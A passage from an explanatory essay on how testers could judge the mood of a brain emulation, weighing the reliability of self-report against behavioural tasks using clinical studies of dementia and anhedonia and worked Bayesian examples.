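If all three are true, the emulation's reports are usually caused by its own mood, so they are evidence of it.

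The claim about faithful emulations is true almost by definition. The main uncertainties are how well the donor knew their own mood and whether copying preserved the route from mood to self-report.

### How well people know their own moods

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic attack on introspection, argues that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, of their response to it, or of the connection between the two. When they explain themselves, they mostly rely on general beliefs about what causes what. In one demonstration, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. They gave reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned the pair's position.

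The usual reply is that this evidence is mainly about causes. A man with an underactive thyroid may wrongly blame his job for his low mood, but he still reports the low mood correctly, which is all that most questions on a depression scale require. This reply is mostly convincing, but if people can be unaware of their own responses, as Nisbett and Wilson claim, they might sometimes miss a feeling altogether.

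Other researchers also disputed their more sweeping conclusions. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their view that psychologists could ignore any argument based on introspection with Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports are a rich source of data when combined with other data. Critics who reanalysed one of the experiments behind the 1977 argument found that the subjects had some access to their mental processes.

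In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people make gross errors about their current experience, even when they reflect on it carefully. Emotion is one of his main examples. People disagree about whether an emotion consists entirely of bodily sensations, and about whether all joy has something distinctive in common. He also describes sincerely denying that he is angry while his wife reads the anger in his face.

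Uncertainty about what experiences of joy have in common is not a serious obstacle to testing mood, because someone can know they are sad without knowing whether the sadness is all in their chest. The unnoticed anger is more worrying, but it is a passing irritation. A person has many more chances to notice a low mood that lasts for weeks, though a mood that sinks slowly enough may come to seem normal.

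Healthy people's reports agree fairly well with what others observe. In *Self- versus caregiver-reported apathy across neurological disorders*, Zhao, Scholcz and colleagues (2025) asked 19 healthy older people and their partners the same questions about the older person's apathy, meaning a loss of motivation. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.74. They may agree partly because people tell their partners how they feel. Still, we can reasonably accept that most donors' reports are usually caused by their moods. Testers could check a particular donor before the scan by comparing the donor's daily mood ratings with a partner's ratings of the donor's mood.

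### When the route is damaged

It is much less certain that a particular emulation has kept this route, because brain damage can break the link between a state and the report of it while leaving conversation intact. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people with a paralysed left arm insist that they can move it, an extreme form of anosognosia. A patient asked to clap may raise her right hand and say that she has clapped. She may otherwise speak normally and even complain of a headache, so a sensible conversation with an emulation would not show that it could report its mood.

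Anosognosia is common in dementia. In a review of 46 studies, Gallingani and colleagues give estimates ranging from 20 to 80 per cent for people with Alzheimer's disease, and up to 75 per cent for people with frontotemporal dementias, which affect the front and sides of the brain. The range is probably wide because some patients were more ill than others and researchers measured awareness in different ways. Some rely on a clinician's judgement, some compare patients' predictions of their test results with the actual results, and others compare patients' answers with a carer's.

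*Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* describes a common questionnaire in which the patient and the carer separately answer the same 30 questions about the patient, each scored from 0 (never) to 3 (always). The result is the carer's total minus the patient's. If the carer's total is 50 and the patient's is 20, the discrepancy is 30 points, which researchers treat as unawareness.

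Most studies in the review found that patients who were less aware of their deficits were less depressed. Perhaps not knowing about an illness protects people from distress, or perhaps depressed people judge their own abilities more harshly. The unaware patients may also be just as depressed but not notice it, which is termed affective anosognosia in the review. In one of the studies, of 47 patients, less aware patients were *more* depressed according to their carers, but awareness had no detectable link with the patients' own depression scores. An emulation that is unaware of its poor eyesight and says it is happy could fit any of these explanations.

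Awareness can also fail in one area and not in another. Gallingani and colleagues cite evidence that patients' unawareness of having a disease was associated with unawareness of their apathy, but not of their depressive symptoms. *Awareness of disease in dementia* reports that patients and carers disagreed most about thinking and everyday tasks, and less about social, family and emotional relationships. So how accurately an emulation judges its memory may not show how accurately it judges its mood.

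Confabulation is a different failure, in which people fill gaps in memory with false accounts that they believe. A man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, may say that he went to work yesterday when he has been on a ward for a month. If he fills in a questionnaire about the past two weeks, he may describe two pleasant weeks that never happened. Questions about how he feels now don't depend on that memory, so they are more reliable for an emulation with a similar fault.

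People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. Someone with alexithymia and depression might go to the doctor about tiredness and a tight chest and answer "I don't know" when asked if they are sad. The best-known measure, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, is itself a self-report questionnaire, so it detects only people who are aware of these difficulties. If people recognise emotions partly by sensing their bodies, an emulation with a crude simulated body might develop alexithymia that the donor never had. If the donor did have it, even a perfect copy would report its mood unreliably.

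### Patients' answers compared with carers'

Patients with Alzheimer's disease seem to understate low mood more often than they fail to notice it at all. *The Specificity of Depressive Symptoms in Patients With Alzheimer’s Disease* (2001) compared 233 patients' answers on the Hamilton scale with those of their carers. Carers gave 92 patients at least 2 points out of 4 for depressed mood, and 42 of these patients (46 per cent) also scored at least 2 by their own account. Carers gave 62 other patients no points, and only four of those scored 2 or more by their own account. Patients were therefore about seven times as likely to report low mood if their carers saw it than if their carers saw none. This ratio somewhat overstates the agreement between patients and carers, because the analysis left out 79 patients to whom carers had given 1 point.

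Only three patients denied low mood altogether when their carers' answers indicated depression. On the Hamilton scale, a score of 1 means a person admits to sadness only when asked, and a score of 2 means they bring it up themselves. Many of the patients who scored below 2 had apparently noticed that they were low and would say so if asked. Testers should therefore ask an emulation directly about its mood rather than wait for it to complain.

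Agreement between self-ratings and observer ratings of depression declines gradually as thinking gets worse. *Lower cognitive function attenuates the convergence between self‐ratings and observer ratings* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 2,533 older people in Seoul on the Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS), a yes-or-no questionnaire, with clinicians' ratings based mainly on interviews with carers. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both methods put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

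| Group | Agreement on sadness | Agreement on apathy |
|---|---|---|
| No cognitive impairment | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The patients' reports of sadness were only slightly less useful. In some disagreements, people reported depression that nobody else saw, and in others they reported none despite severe symptoms. O'Sullivan (2022) found much weaker agreement in people with dementia, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

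The clearest sign that insight affects self-report separately from general mental ability comes from apathy. Zhao and colleagues studied 335 patients with various neurological conditions, of whom 21 per cent were apathetic by their own account and 44 per cent by their carers'. In the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which is known for loss of insight, the figures were 30 and 81 per cent, and patients' and carers' scores did not correlate significantly (0.12). Patients with Alzheimer's disease did about as badly on a test of thinking and memory, but their figures were much closer, at 28 and 43 per cent. Apathy is not the same as low mood, so people may fail to notice sadness less often than they fail to notice apathy.

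One study compared 121 older people in Houston who had dementia, depression, both or neither. Participants' awareness of their deficits helped predict how accurately they reported depression, but the severity of their cognitive impairment did not. An emulation's general intelligence may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can report its mood accurately.

### When the Geriatric Depression Scale stops working

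Researchers have looked for a level of impairment below which the Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS) is no longer valid. *Validity of Self-Reports in Dementia Research*, by Bedard, Squire and colleagues, used the records of 1,465 people at a memory clinic. People who scored 18 or less out of 30 on a brief test of mental function left more GDS questions unanswered than those who scored 29 or 30. Research on nursing home residents supports using the full 30-question GDS down to a score of 15 on the same kind of test.

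However, a fixed limit may give false confidence. Kwak and colleagues found lower agreement even among the less cognitively able half of people with no diagnosed impairment. *Differential item functioning of the Geriatric Depression Scale‐short form* (2026) advises caution with the 15-question version even in people with mild or questionable impairment. One question asks whether the person has more memory problems than most people. Someone with dementia might truthfully say yes without being depressed, and so might an emulation with a faulty memory.

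Cut-offs can also change. In *Reliability and Validity of the Geriatric Depression Scale* (2023), a study of 117 Portuguese people with mild to moderate decline, the best cut-off on the short version was 9, rather than the more usual 5 or 6. Its sensitivity was 90 per cent and its specificity 62 per cent, so a high score was only 2.4 times as likely in a depressed person as in one who was not.

A single answer can still be useful. Helwick, in *Use Objective Test Results as Your Guide*, describes a study of 163 older people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Those who said they had lost interest in things were almost three times as likely to be depressed as those who did not. Cognitive impairment makes self-report less useful, but there seems to be no point within mild or moderate impairment at which people's answers suddenly become worthless.

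### The carer's mood

Carers also make mistakes, although all these comparisons treat the carer or clinician as roughly right. *The Diagnosis and Treatment of Depression in Dementia* notes that carers sometimes mistake symptoms of dementia for depression. Their own state also seems to influence their answers. In *Assessment of apathy in neurological patients using the Apathy Motivation Index*, the gap between carers' and patients' ratings of apathy was only weakly related to the patients' mental ability, but moderately related to how burdened the carers felt. *To Know or Not to Know*, a 2025 editorial, describes a study of couples in which poorer agreement was associated with more stress in the carer.

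An exhausted husband might see his wife as more apathetic than she is, or he might be exhausted from looking after a wife who really is very apathetic. One study tried to separate these possibilities by having carers rate both the person they looked after and the same standard example of depression on video. The carers' moods were not linked to their ratings of the video but were moderately linked to their ratings of the patient. This suggests that low mood does not make carers see more depression in people generally. It may still affect how they see someone they love, or living with a depressed person may have lowered their mood.

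Anyone who rates an emulation's mood could first rate a standard video in this way, though an accurate rating would show only that they know what depression looks like.

### Two emulations with misleading answers

An emulation might say that it is well and add, "I've always been a cheerful person. I love my garden, and I can't wait for the next concert," even though it hasn't visited its simulated garden for a month and turned the last concert off after two minutes. In this case, it answers questions about how it feels by retrieving the donor's remembered view of themselves. Its memory and language are working, and it isn't lying, but its present mood has no influence on the answer.

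People with dementia may do something slightly similar. Lesney (2005), in *Dementia Affects Patient's View of Self-Identity Roles*, reports a study of 102 people at day centres and nursing homes, who rated their past and present roles in life differently than their families and carers did. The parallel is loose, because the disagreement doesn't show that the patients were repeating old opinions of themselves or that the carers were right.

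Testers could ask this emulation questions it can't answer from the donor's memories, such as whether it felt better this morning than last night, and what it felt when it turned the concert off. If it keeps talking about what it has always been like, or if its ratings never change, it is probably describing the donor. It might also be cheerful but tired of gardening, so the abandoned garden doesn't prove that its mood is low.

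In the opposite case, an emulation says that everything is hopeless and that it can't bear another day, yet it chooses music over silence, works hard to hear a new song, and scores normally on the mood tasks. A fault in how it selects words makes it say "hopeless" when it means "hopeful", as people with aphasia sometimes say "hot" when they mean "cold".

To test whether the emulation uses emotional words correctly, researchers could ask it to describe other people's feelings. If it says that a bride dancing at her wedding is in despair, its emotional vocabulary is unreliable. It could also report its own mood without words, by choosing a picture or voice recording that matches how it feels. If it describes the bride correctly and still chooses the most miserable picture for itself, faulty vocabulary is unlikely to explain its reports of low mood.

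Normal choices by the emulation would not justify skipping these questions. Ramli and colleagues' depressed patients scored normally with emotional faces, and Dillon and colleagues' patients still favoured the better-rewarded key. Until testers find a fault in the emulation's language, they should assume that it may mean what it says.

### Checking the reporting route

Testers can check an emulation's self-reports by asking questions whose answers they already know. Questions about the donor's life test comprehension and memory, but testers also need questions about the emulation's present state. They could warm or cool its simulated hand and ask which they had done, or play a faint tone on half the trials and ask whether it heard anything. To detect confabulation, they could ask whether it enjoyed yesterday's boat trip when there was none. If it describes the trip, it will need much closer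 checking. Even an emulation that can report a cold hand may be unable to report sadness, just as the stroke patient could report her headache but not her paralysis.

The 15-question GDS includes reversed items, on which "no" rather than "yes" points to depression. *Exploratory analysis of depressive symptom trajectories* gives the scoring. Ten questions, such as "Do you feel that your life is empty?", score a point for "yes", and five, such as "Do you feel happy most of the time?", score a point for "no". A total of 6 or more indicates depressive symptoms. An emulation that said yes to everything would score 10 and look depressed, while one that said no to everything would score 5, just below the cutoff. One that answered at random would score 6 or more about 85 per cent of the time.

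Contradictory answers would reveal all three patterns. For example, someone who says yes to everything claims both to be happy most of the time and to have an empty life. But consistent answers can still be wrong. In Kwak and colleagues' study, the GDS answers of the most impaired patients were about as consistent with each other as those of healthy people (Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 and 0.85), but they agreed less with what others observed. An emulation that repeats the donor's cheerful view of themselves would also answer every reversed question consistently.

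Testers could ask about mood in words, then with shaded circles, then by having the emulation say which of two characters in a film feels more as it does. Disagreement between the answers would suggest trouble with words or with understanding the task. Different people should also ask, including someone who has no power to pause or edit the emulation and can credibly promise not to pass on the answer. If the emulation reports a lower mood to that person, it has probably been hiding its mood from the others. It would have no reason to trust the promise if it knew that its makers could read its memory. Changing the question or the listener won't help if the emulation hasn't noticed how it feels.

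**Reports after small pleasant events.** This check comes closest to testing whether an emulation's reports follow its feelings. Small events can predictably change how people say they feel, as the juice did in Neville and colleagues' experiment. Testers could give an emulation 20 small treats and 20 neutral events in random order and ask it to rate its mood from 0 to 10 after each. If its ratings vary by about 1.5 points for other reasons, the difference between the two averages will have a standard error of about 0.5, so a true lift of one point would usually be detectable.

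The emulation could pass by guessing, because it knows that people are supposed to enjoy treats and might remember how much the donor liked a certain song. Testers could make guessing harder by giving it the same small prize both when it expects less and when it expects more, and by using music that the donor never heard. The emulation could still guess, since most people know that a pleasant surprise feels good.

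Failing the check is ambiguous too. An emulation with severe anhedonia might get no pleasure from the treats and report this accurately, so flat ratings could come from faulty self-report or from the condition the testers are looking for. Varied ratings would at least show that something about the events affects the reports, but they wouldn't show that the emulation rates its overall mood accurately. It could report every small pleasure correctly while always rating its mood three points too high.

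## Combining task scores with self-report

An emulation's mood tests may give conflicting results. For example, it may show a weak response bias and call faint smiles sad, but say that it feels well and describe a pleasant morning. Before deciding which result to believe, testers should know that task scores and self-report often conflict in living people with healthy brains.

### How well the two agree in living people

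Slaney, Perkins and colleagues (2023), in *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation*, compared 32 people who scored high for anhedonia on the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale with 34 who scored low. None reported a mental illness. In one task, they chose repeatedly between an easy job and a hard one. The easy job was pressing a button 30 times in seven seconds for 50p. The hard one was pressing it 98 times in 21 seconds, with the little finger of the weaker hand, for up to £2. The high-anhedonia group chose the hard job 29 per cent of the time and the low-anhedonia group 36 per cent (p = 0.039). Without one unusual participant, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.11).

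The same people sipped sugar solutions of different strengths and said whether they could taste any sugar. The high-anhedonia group needed a stronger solution to taste it (p = 0.037). In a third task, both groups pushed a joystick equally hard to catch a moving dot and win points. Willingness to take the hard job and sensitivity to sugar were both related to anhedonia, but they had essentially no correlation with each other (−0.02).

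The questionnaire scores were not stable either. Slaney and colleagues had chosen 101 people by their scores online, but 35 of them, including 25 of the 57 who had scored high, no longer met the cut-off when they came to the laboratory. Some of those high scorers had probably just had a bad week when they first answered.

The larger 2026 bandit study, *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, screened 1,000 people online and selected 111 with marked anhedonia and 95 with almost none. In each of 200 trials, participants picked one of three options. Each option's chance of a win and chance of a loss drifted separately. The groups differed by only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations in how fast they learned and how strongly they responded to wins and losses. The data were three to six times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed. A small deficit might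 still exist, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.39 standard deviations or more. If anything, though, the anhedonic group was slightly more sensitive to reward. By contrast, scores on two anhedonia questionnaires correlated at 0.60 among the people screened.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks and a set of mental health questionnaires. Only two of the tasks, a four-option bandit and a test of willingness to make mental effort, were linked to symptoms, and only weakly. One of the other three was a version of the PRT, but it is not a fair test of the original. The researchers told participants in advance which answer was better rewarded, so nobody had to learn it, and their model estimated reward sensitivity poorly. In simulated participants,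 the estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.46.

Some studies find a link between task scores and self-report. Frey, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Anhedonia in Relation to Reward and Effort Learning in Young People*, had 132 people learn which shapes led to chocolate, pictures of puppies or money. People who said they looked forward less to pleasures tended to learn less well (a correlation of 0.21), but how much they said they enjoyed pleasures at the time had no detectable link to learning.

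Correlations this low are normal in psychology. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) collected figures from large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, attitudes to risk and creativity. The average correlation between tasks and self-report ranged from 0 to 0.20. At 0.20, one measure accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the other. For tasks that measure cognitive biases, *Same same, but different* reports no consistent association with self-report in healthy young adults.

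Nobody has a good overall figure for how closely self-report and behavioural measures of anhedonia correlate. Penninx, Kas and colleagues (2026) say in *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment* that information on this is limited, and they recommend using both kinds of measure. Their paper reports on a two-day meeting in January 2026 of 24 researchers, drug developers and people with experience of mental illness. It also cites a trial in which PRT scores and other markers guided the choice of antidepressant. In that trial, 71 per cent of patients with the markers responded to treatment, compared with 43 per cent of those without them. This is encouraging, but patients with the markers may have been easier to treat, and the figures do not show how much the PRT contributed.

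### Why the agreement is weak

Part of the explanation is noise. If two measures both contain random error, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between the things they measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose response bias in the PRT and a questionnaire about looking forward to pleasures have a true correlation of 0.5. The test-retest reliability of response bias was 0.59 in Dillon and colleagues' patients, and Frey and colleagues give 0.80 for the questionnaire. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.59 × 0.80), or about 0.34. A researcher who expected 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the task was a poor measure of anhedonia.

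Many tasks have low reliability because of how psychologists designed them. Reliability is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and nearly everyone slows down when the word "red" is printed in green. That makes the effect easy to demonstrate. But if everyone slows down by a similar amount, a little measurement error is enough to obscure the differences between people. Dang and colleagues conclude that tasks like this are unsuitable for diagnosing individuals.

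Noise can't fully explain the weak correlations between task scores and questionnaires. It would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.1 only if the reliabilities of the two measures multiplied to 0.04, for example 0.80 for the questionnaire and 0.05 for the task. The tasks in Pike and colleagues' 2026 study had good to excellent reliability over two weeks, yet their scores were only weakly related to symptoms. Most of the tasks probably measured something the questionnaires didn't.

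A task samples a few minutes of behavior, while a questionnaire covers days or weeks. A task also sets what the subject should do and when. In *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, 132 psychology students pressed a key to show which way an arrow was pointing, and tried to stop themselves if it turned red. Their speed had no detectable link with how much trouble they reported starting things in daily life over the previous four weeks. An emulation might press every key promptly for half an hour, then sit in its simulated room for the rest of the day without starting anything. Dang and colleagues make the related point that tasks encourage people to do their best, whereas on questionnaires people report what they usually do.

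Self-report questions can also be more general than the task. Even two self-reports agree poorly when one is general and the other specific. In Frey and colleagues' study, people's general tendency to look forward to pleasures correlated at only 0.22 with how much they said they liked the chocolate, puppies or money on offer.

Task scores agree better with self-report when the task resembles a questionnaire. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) asked healthy volunteers to rate and choose between imaginary efforts, such as walking up five flights of stairs or filling in an official form. People who found effort more unpleasant in this task also reported more fatigue (absolute correlation 0.47). But people who misjudge their own motivation could also misjudge how unpleasant they would find these efforts,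 so a task is less informative about someone with poor insight when it relies more on people's opinions of themselves.

Low mood may itself cause self-reports to differ from task performance. In the study *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia*, people with anhedonia did as well as others on an effort task but rated their own performance lower. Although these ratings were inaccurate, they were a good sign that something was wrong. An emulation that repeatedly scores 90 per cent but says it did badly therefore deserves some attention.

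When a task and self-report disagree, the task may be the one that's wrong. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* compared a behavioural task with questionnaires for students and their teachers. The teachers' questionnaire had the highest correlation with students' behaviour and school results, though the researchers had expected it to be the worst measure. *Anhedonia relates to reduced striatal reward anticipation in depression* (Daniels, Wellan and colleagues, 2025) found that self-reported anhedonia correlated at 0.63 with clinicians' ratings of depression in patients with depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. This is far higher than any correlation the tasks achieve, even allowing for clinicians' reliance on what patients tell them.

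An emulation's testers would mostly want to follow one subject over time, and for that it matters less if a task is unreliable for comparing people. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people repeatedly did a task that required holding back a response. Changes in a person's score predicted how much that person snacked in the following hour, although differences between people did not predict who snacked more. However, task scores and self-reports don't necessarily agree better when tracked within one person. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* used two tasks of this kind and found only a few significant correlations between changes in people's scores and changes in their reports, all between 0.06 and 0.10 in absolute value.

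### Combining the evidence

Two weakly correlated measures can both be useful. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them, using odds. A 20 per cent chance of low mood means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For each result, testers estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how likely that result is in low mood divided by how likely it is otherwise. They then multiply:

odds after testing = odds before testing × ratio for the task score × ratio for the report

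The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an emulation has a 20 per cent chance of being in low mood, and that it gets a task score that is twice as likely in low mood as otherwise. The score raises the odds of low mood from 0.25 to 0.5, or a 33 per cent chance. The emulation then says that it feels well. If it has good insight into its mood, this answer is a quarter as likely in low mood as otherwise, and the odds fall to 0.125, or an 11 per cent chance. If its insight is poor, the answer is 0.8 times as likely in low mood, and the odds fall only to 0.4, or a 29 per cent chance.

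An emulation that gets a worrying task score but says that it feels well is more likely to be in low mood if it has poor insight. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 emulations are in low mood, and that 80 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800 get the worrying score. If they have good insight, 16 of the 80 and 128 of the 160 say that they feel well, so 16 of the 144 who say so are in low mood, or 11 per cent. If they have poor insight, about 51 of the 80 say that they feel well, along with the same 128 of the 160, so the figure rises to 51 out of 179, or 29 per cent.

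A ratio of 2 overstates the evidence from the task, since a low response bias has a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.5. The table shows how using the lower ratio changes the answer.

| Ratio for the task score | Chance of low mood with good insight | Chance of low mood with poor insight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 23% |
| 1.2 | 7% | 19% |

In every row, the emulation's insight matters more than the strength of the task, so testers would often learn more by checking whether the emulation can report its own states than by running another mood task.

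The ratios for the self-report are invented, but data from patients suggest they are reasonable. In the meta-analysis of the PHQ-9, a score below the cut-off was about 0.18 times as likely in a depressed person as in someone else, so 0.25 is a little cautious. Researchers also compared the answers of patients with Alzheimer's disease with those of their carers. Patients whose carers saw clear low mood were about 0.6 times as likely not to volunteer any low mood as patients whose carers saw none, so a ratio of 0.8 would represent worse insight than theirs.

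Testers can't find out how good an emulation's insight is by asking it. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who rated themselves as better at monitoring their own thinking tended to be slightly worse at it when tested. Testers would have to check the emulation's reports of states they already know, such as a warmed hand, and might still be unsure. If they thought good and poor insight were equally likely, they could average the two ratios, 0.25 and 0.8, to get 0.525, which gives a 21 per cent chance of low mood.

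The starting figure of 20 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows how common low mood would be in emulations. The two answers, 11 and 29 per cent, would fall to 3 and 8 per cent if the starting figure were 5 per cent, and rise to 25 and 52 per cent if it were 40 per cent. Testers who disagree about the starting figure can at least check whether their disagreement affects what they should do.

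### When to act

Whether a 29 per cent chance of low mood is enough to act on depends on what the action would cost. Let p be the chance of low mood, C the cost of intervening when there was no need, and L the loss from leaving low mood untreated when the intervention would have relieved it. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The two are equal when

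p = C / (C + L)

If p is higher than this, intervening is better. If L is four times C, the threshold is 20 per cent. Although both emulations said the same thing, testers should intervene with the one with poor insight, whose p is 29 per cent, and leave the one with good insight alone for now, because its p is 11 per cent.

Each intervention has its own threshold. Offering company or better music to an emulation has almost no downside. If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 per cent, and testers should make the offer in both cases. If rewriting an emulation's reward system would do four times as much harm as the low mood it might relieve, the threshold is 80 per cent, and neither emulation is close to it. An intervention that often fails also has a higher threshold. If it works only half the time, L is effectively half as large, and the 20 per cent threshold rises to 33 per cent.

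Whether testers should multiply p by the chance that the emulation has any experiences depends on the harm a needless intervention would do. If it would distress the emulation, that harm also occurs only if the emulation can feel. The chance of feeling then reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm of intervening equally, so the threshold for p stays the same. If a needless intervention would instead waste engineers' time, that time is lost whether or not the emulation can feel. Testers should then compare the threshold with the chance that the emulation both feels and is in low mood.

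### Four combinations of language and insight

Language and insight can be impaired separately, and they affect self-report differently. The next table continues the invented example, starting after the task score has raised the chance of low mood to 33 per cent. With good insight, 80 per cent of emulations report their mood correctly, whether it is low or not. With poor insight, 64 per cent of those in low mood say they feel well. Impaired language reverses one answer in five at random.

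| Language | Insight | Chance of low mood if it says it feels well | Chance of low mood if it says it feels miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Good | 11% | 67% |
| Impaired | Good | 19% | 52% |
| Intact | Poor | 29% | 47% |
| Impaired | Poor | 30% | 39% |

If an emulation has poor insight into its own mood, its report "I feel well" is almost no evidence that it feels well. "I feel miserable" is still some evidence of misery, at least if poor insight usually leads emulations to overlook misery rather than invent it. Random language errors make both reports weaker evidence.

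When language and insight are both intact, testers should rely mainly on what the emulation says. It can answer all of a questionnaire except the questions about its body, and it can add details that no task would reveal, such as that evenings are the worst or that it misses its dog. All the mood tasks are usable, mostly to notice something the emulation hasn't mentioned. If it says it is miserable but its scores are normal, testers should believe it, because many depressed patients have normal scores. If it says it is well but its scores are poor, testers should look for an ordinary explanation, such as a dislike of the reward, and let it talk to someone who has no power over it. If it still says it is well, they should usually believe it.

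An emulation with impaired language and good insight knows how it feels but has trouble saying so. It might still manage yes-or-no questions or a picture scale. Repeating the question helps because random slips tend to cancel out. If testers ask three times and the majority answer is "I feel well", the chance of low mood is 15 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if they ask once.

Tasks that require words, such as the facial expression recognition task or a test of word recall, are less suitable for this emulation than the ambiguous midpoint task and the PRT. If the emulation can't follow the instructions, it could learn the rules from rewards, as animals do. When its answers on the picture scale conflict with its task scores, testers should first suspect that it has misunderstood the scale or pressed the wrong button, and check by asking it questions whose answers they already know.

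An emulation with intact language but poor insight is the most likely to mislead testers, because it sounds convincing. Jaffré and colleagues cite patients' often poor insight as one reason to supplement questionnaires with tasks. Testers can use all the tasks here, and should give them more weight than in the other cases where language is intact. They should also record what the emulation does unprompted, since a task may not detect a loss of initiative. They should take any complaint seriously, and prefer questions about the present moment to ones about life in general.

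We would expect self-report and task scores to disagree when an emulation has poor insight into its mood, but disagreement doesn't prove that its insight is poor. The tasks are so noisy that many contented emulations would get a bad score. If testers treated every "I feel well" that followed a bad score as a sign of poor insight, an emulation that scored badly could never convince them that it was well. Testers should assess insight separately, preferably before they see the emulation's mood scores.

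When both language and insight are impaired, self-report adds very little. If the emulation fails yes-or-no questions with known answers, testers should leave its answers about mood out of the calculation rather than count them as weak evidence that it is well. They would then depend on tasks it can learn from reward alone, on what it approaches and avoids, and on comparisons with the donor's earlier scores. If the tasks disagree, testers have no trustworthy report to help them decide between the results. Their estimate of the chance of low mood will stay close to where it started, and they will mostly be limited to interventions that are easy and harmless.

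### One fault behind several results

The calculations so far multiply the ratios, which is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the emulation is in low mood. The main objection to combining tests is that a single fault could distort several of them at once. Suppose an emulation forgets pleasant events within a few minutes. It can't build up a preference for the better-rewarded key in the PRT. It turns down hard work for a prize because it doesn't remember enjoying the last one. When someone asks whether it has enjoyed anything in the past two weeks, it says no. Both tasks and the self-report suggest low mood, though the emulation may be content from moment to moment.

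Another example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose again that the chance of low mood starts at 20 per cent, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that makes all three results bad whatever the emulation's mood. Without the fault, each result turns out badly 40 per cent of the time in low mood and 20 per cent otherwise, so each bad result has a ratio of 2.

| Bad results so far | Chance of low mood if testers ignore the fault | Chance of low mood if they allow for it |
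|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 29% |
| Two | 50% | 31% |
| Three | 67% | 27% |

If testers allow for the fault, the second bad result barely changes the probability of low mood, and the third slightly lowers it. Three bad results in a row would be unlikely without the fault, even in low mood, so after the third there is an 85 per cent chance that the emulation has the fault. An emulation with the fault would get the same results in any mood. Testers who simply multiplied the ratios would wrongly become more confident of low mood with each test.

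Task scores and self-report can also give false reassurance when they share a cause. If builders adjusted an emulation to match its cheerful donor, the adjustment could produce both normal scores and a cheerful report.

Testers can best answer the objection by choosing tests that depend on different abilities. They could use sounds for the ambiguous midpoint task, faces for the morph task and a question about the present moment, which requires no memory of past pleasures. A fault in vision, hearing or memory would then be less likely to spoil all three. They could also add a control test that the suspected fault would spoil but low mood would not. For the forgetful emulation, this could be an easy test of whether it remembers which of two boxes held a treat ten minutes earlier. If passing this test reduced the chance of the fault from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of low mood after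 three bad results would be 51 per cent instead of 27 per cent.

Recordings from the emulation's simulated brain might provide another kind of evidence. Among the depressed patients in Daniels and colleagues' study, those who reported more anhedonia had a weaker response in the putamen, part of the brain's reward system, while they waited for a chance to win or avoid losing money. The researchers did not find this pattern in patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Engineers could look for the same weak response in an emulation without asking it anything. But a fault in the simulated reward system could weaken both the putamen response and the emulation's response bias, so the recordings would not be a fully independent check.

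It is also hard to know in advance which tests are independent. Slaney and colleagues found no correlation between their effort and taste tasks, but they tested people with working brains, and a fault in an emulation could affect two abilities that vary separately in people. The tasks may also be uncorrelated because they measure different parts of anhedonia. If so, an emulation that tastes sugar normally but won't work for a prize hasn't given contradictory results, and its normal taste score isn't a reason to discount its low effort score.

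Testers who can't rule out a shared fault should therefore report a range instead of a single figure. Distrusting the evidence means moving each ratio towards 1, which brings the result back towards the starting 20 per cent rather than 50. In the example with two bad results, the range would run from 31 per cent if the fault is possible to 50 per cent if it isn't. With an action threshold of 20 per cent, testers should intervene either way. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the right choice depends on whether the emulation has the fault, and a memory test would help more than a third mood task.
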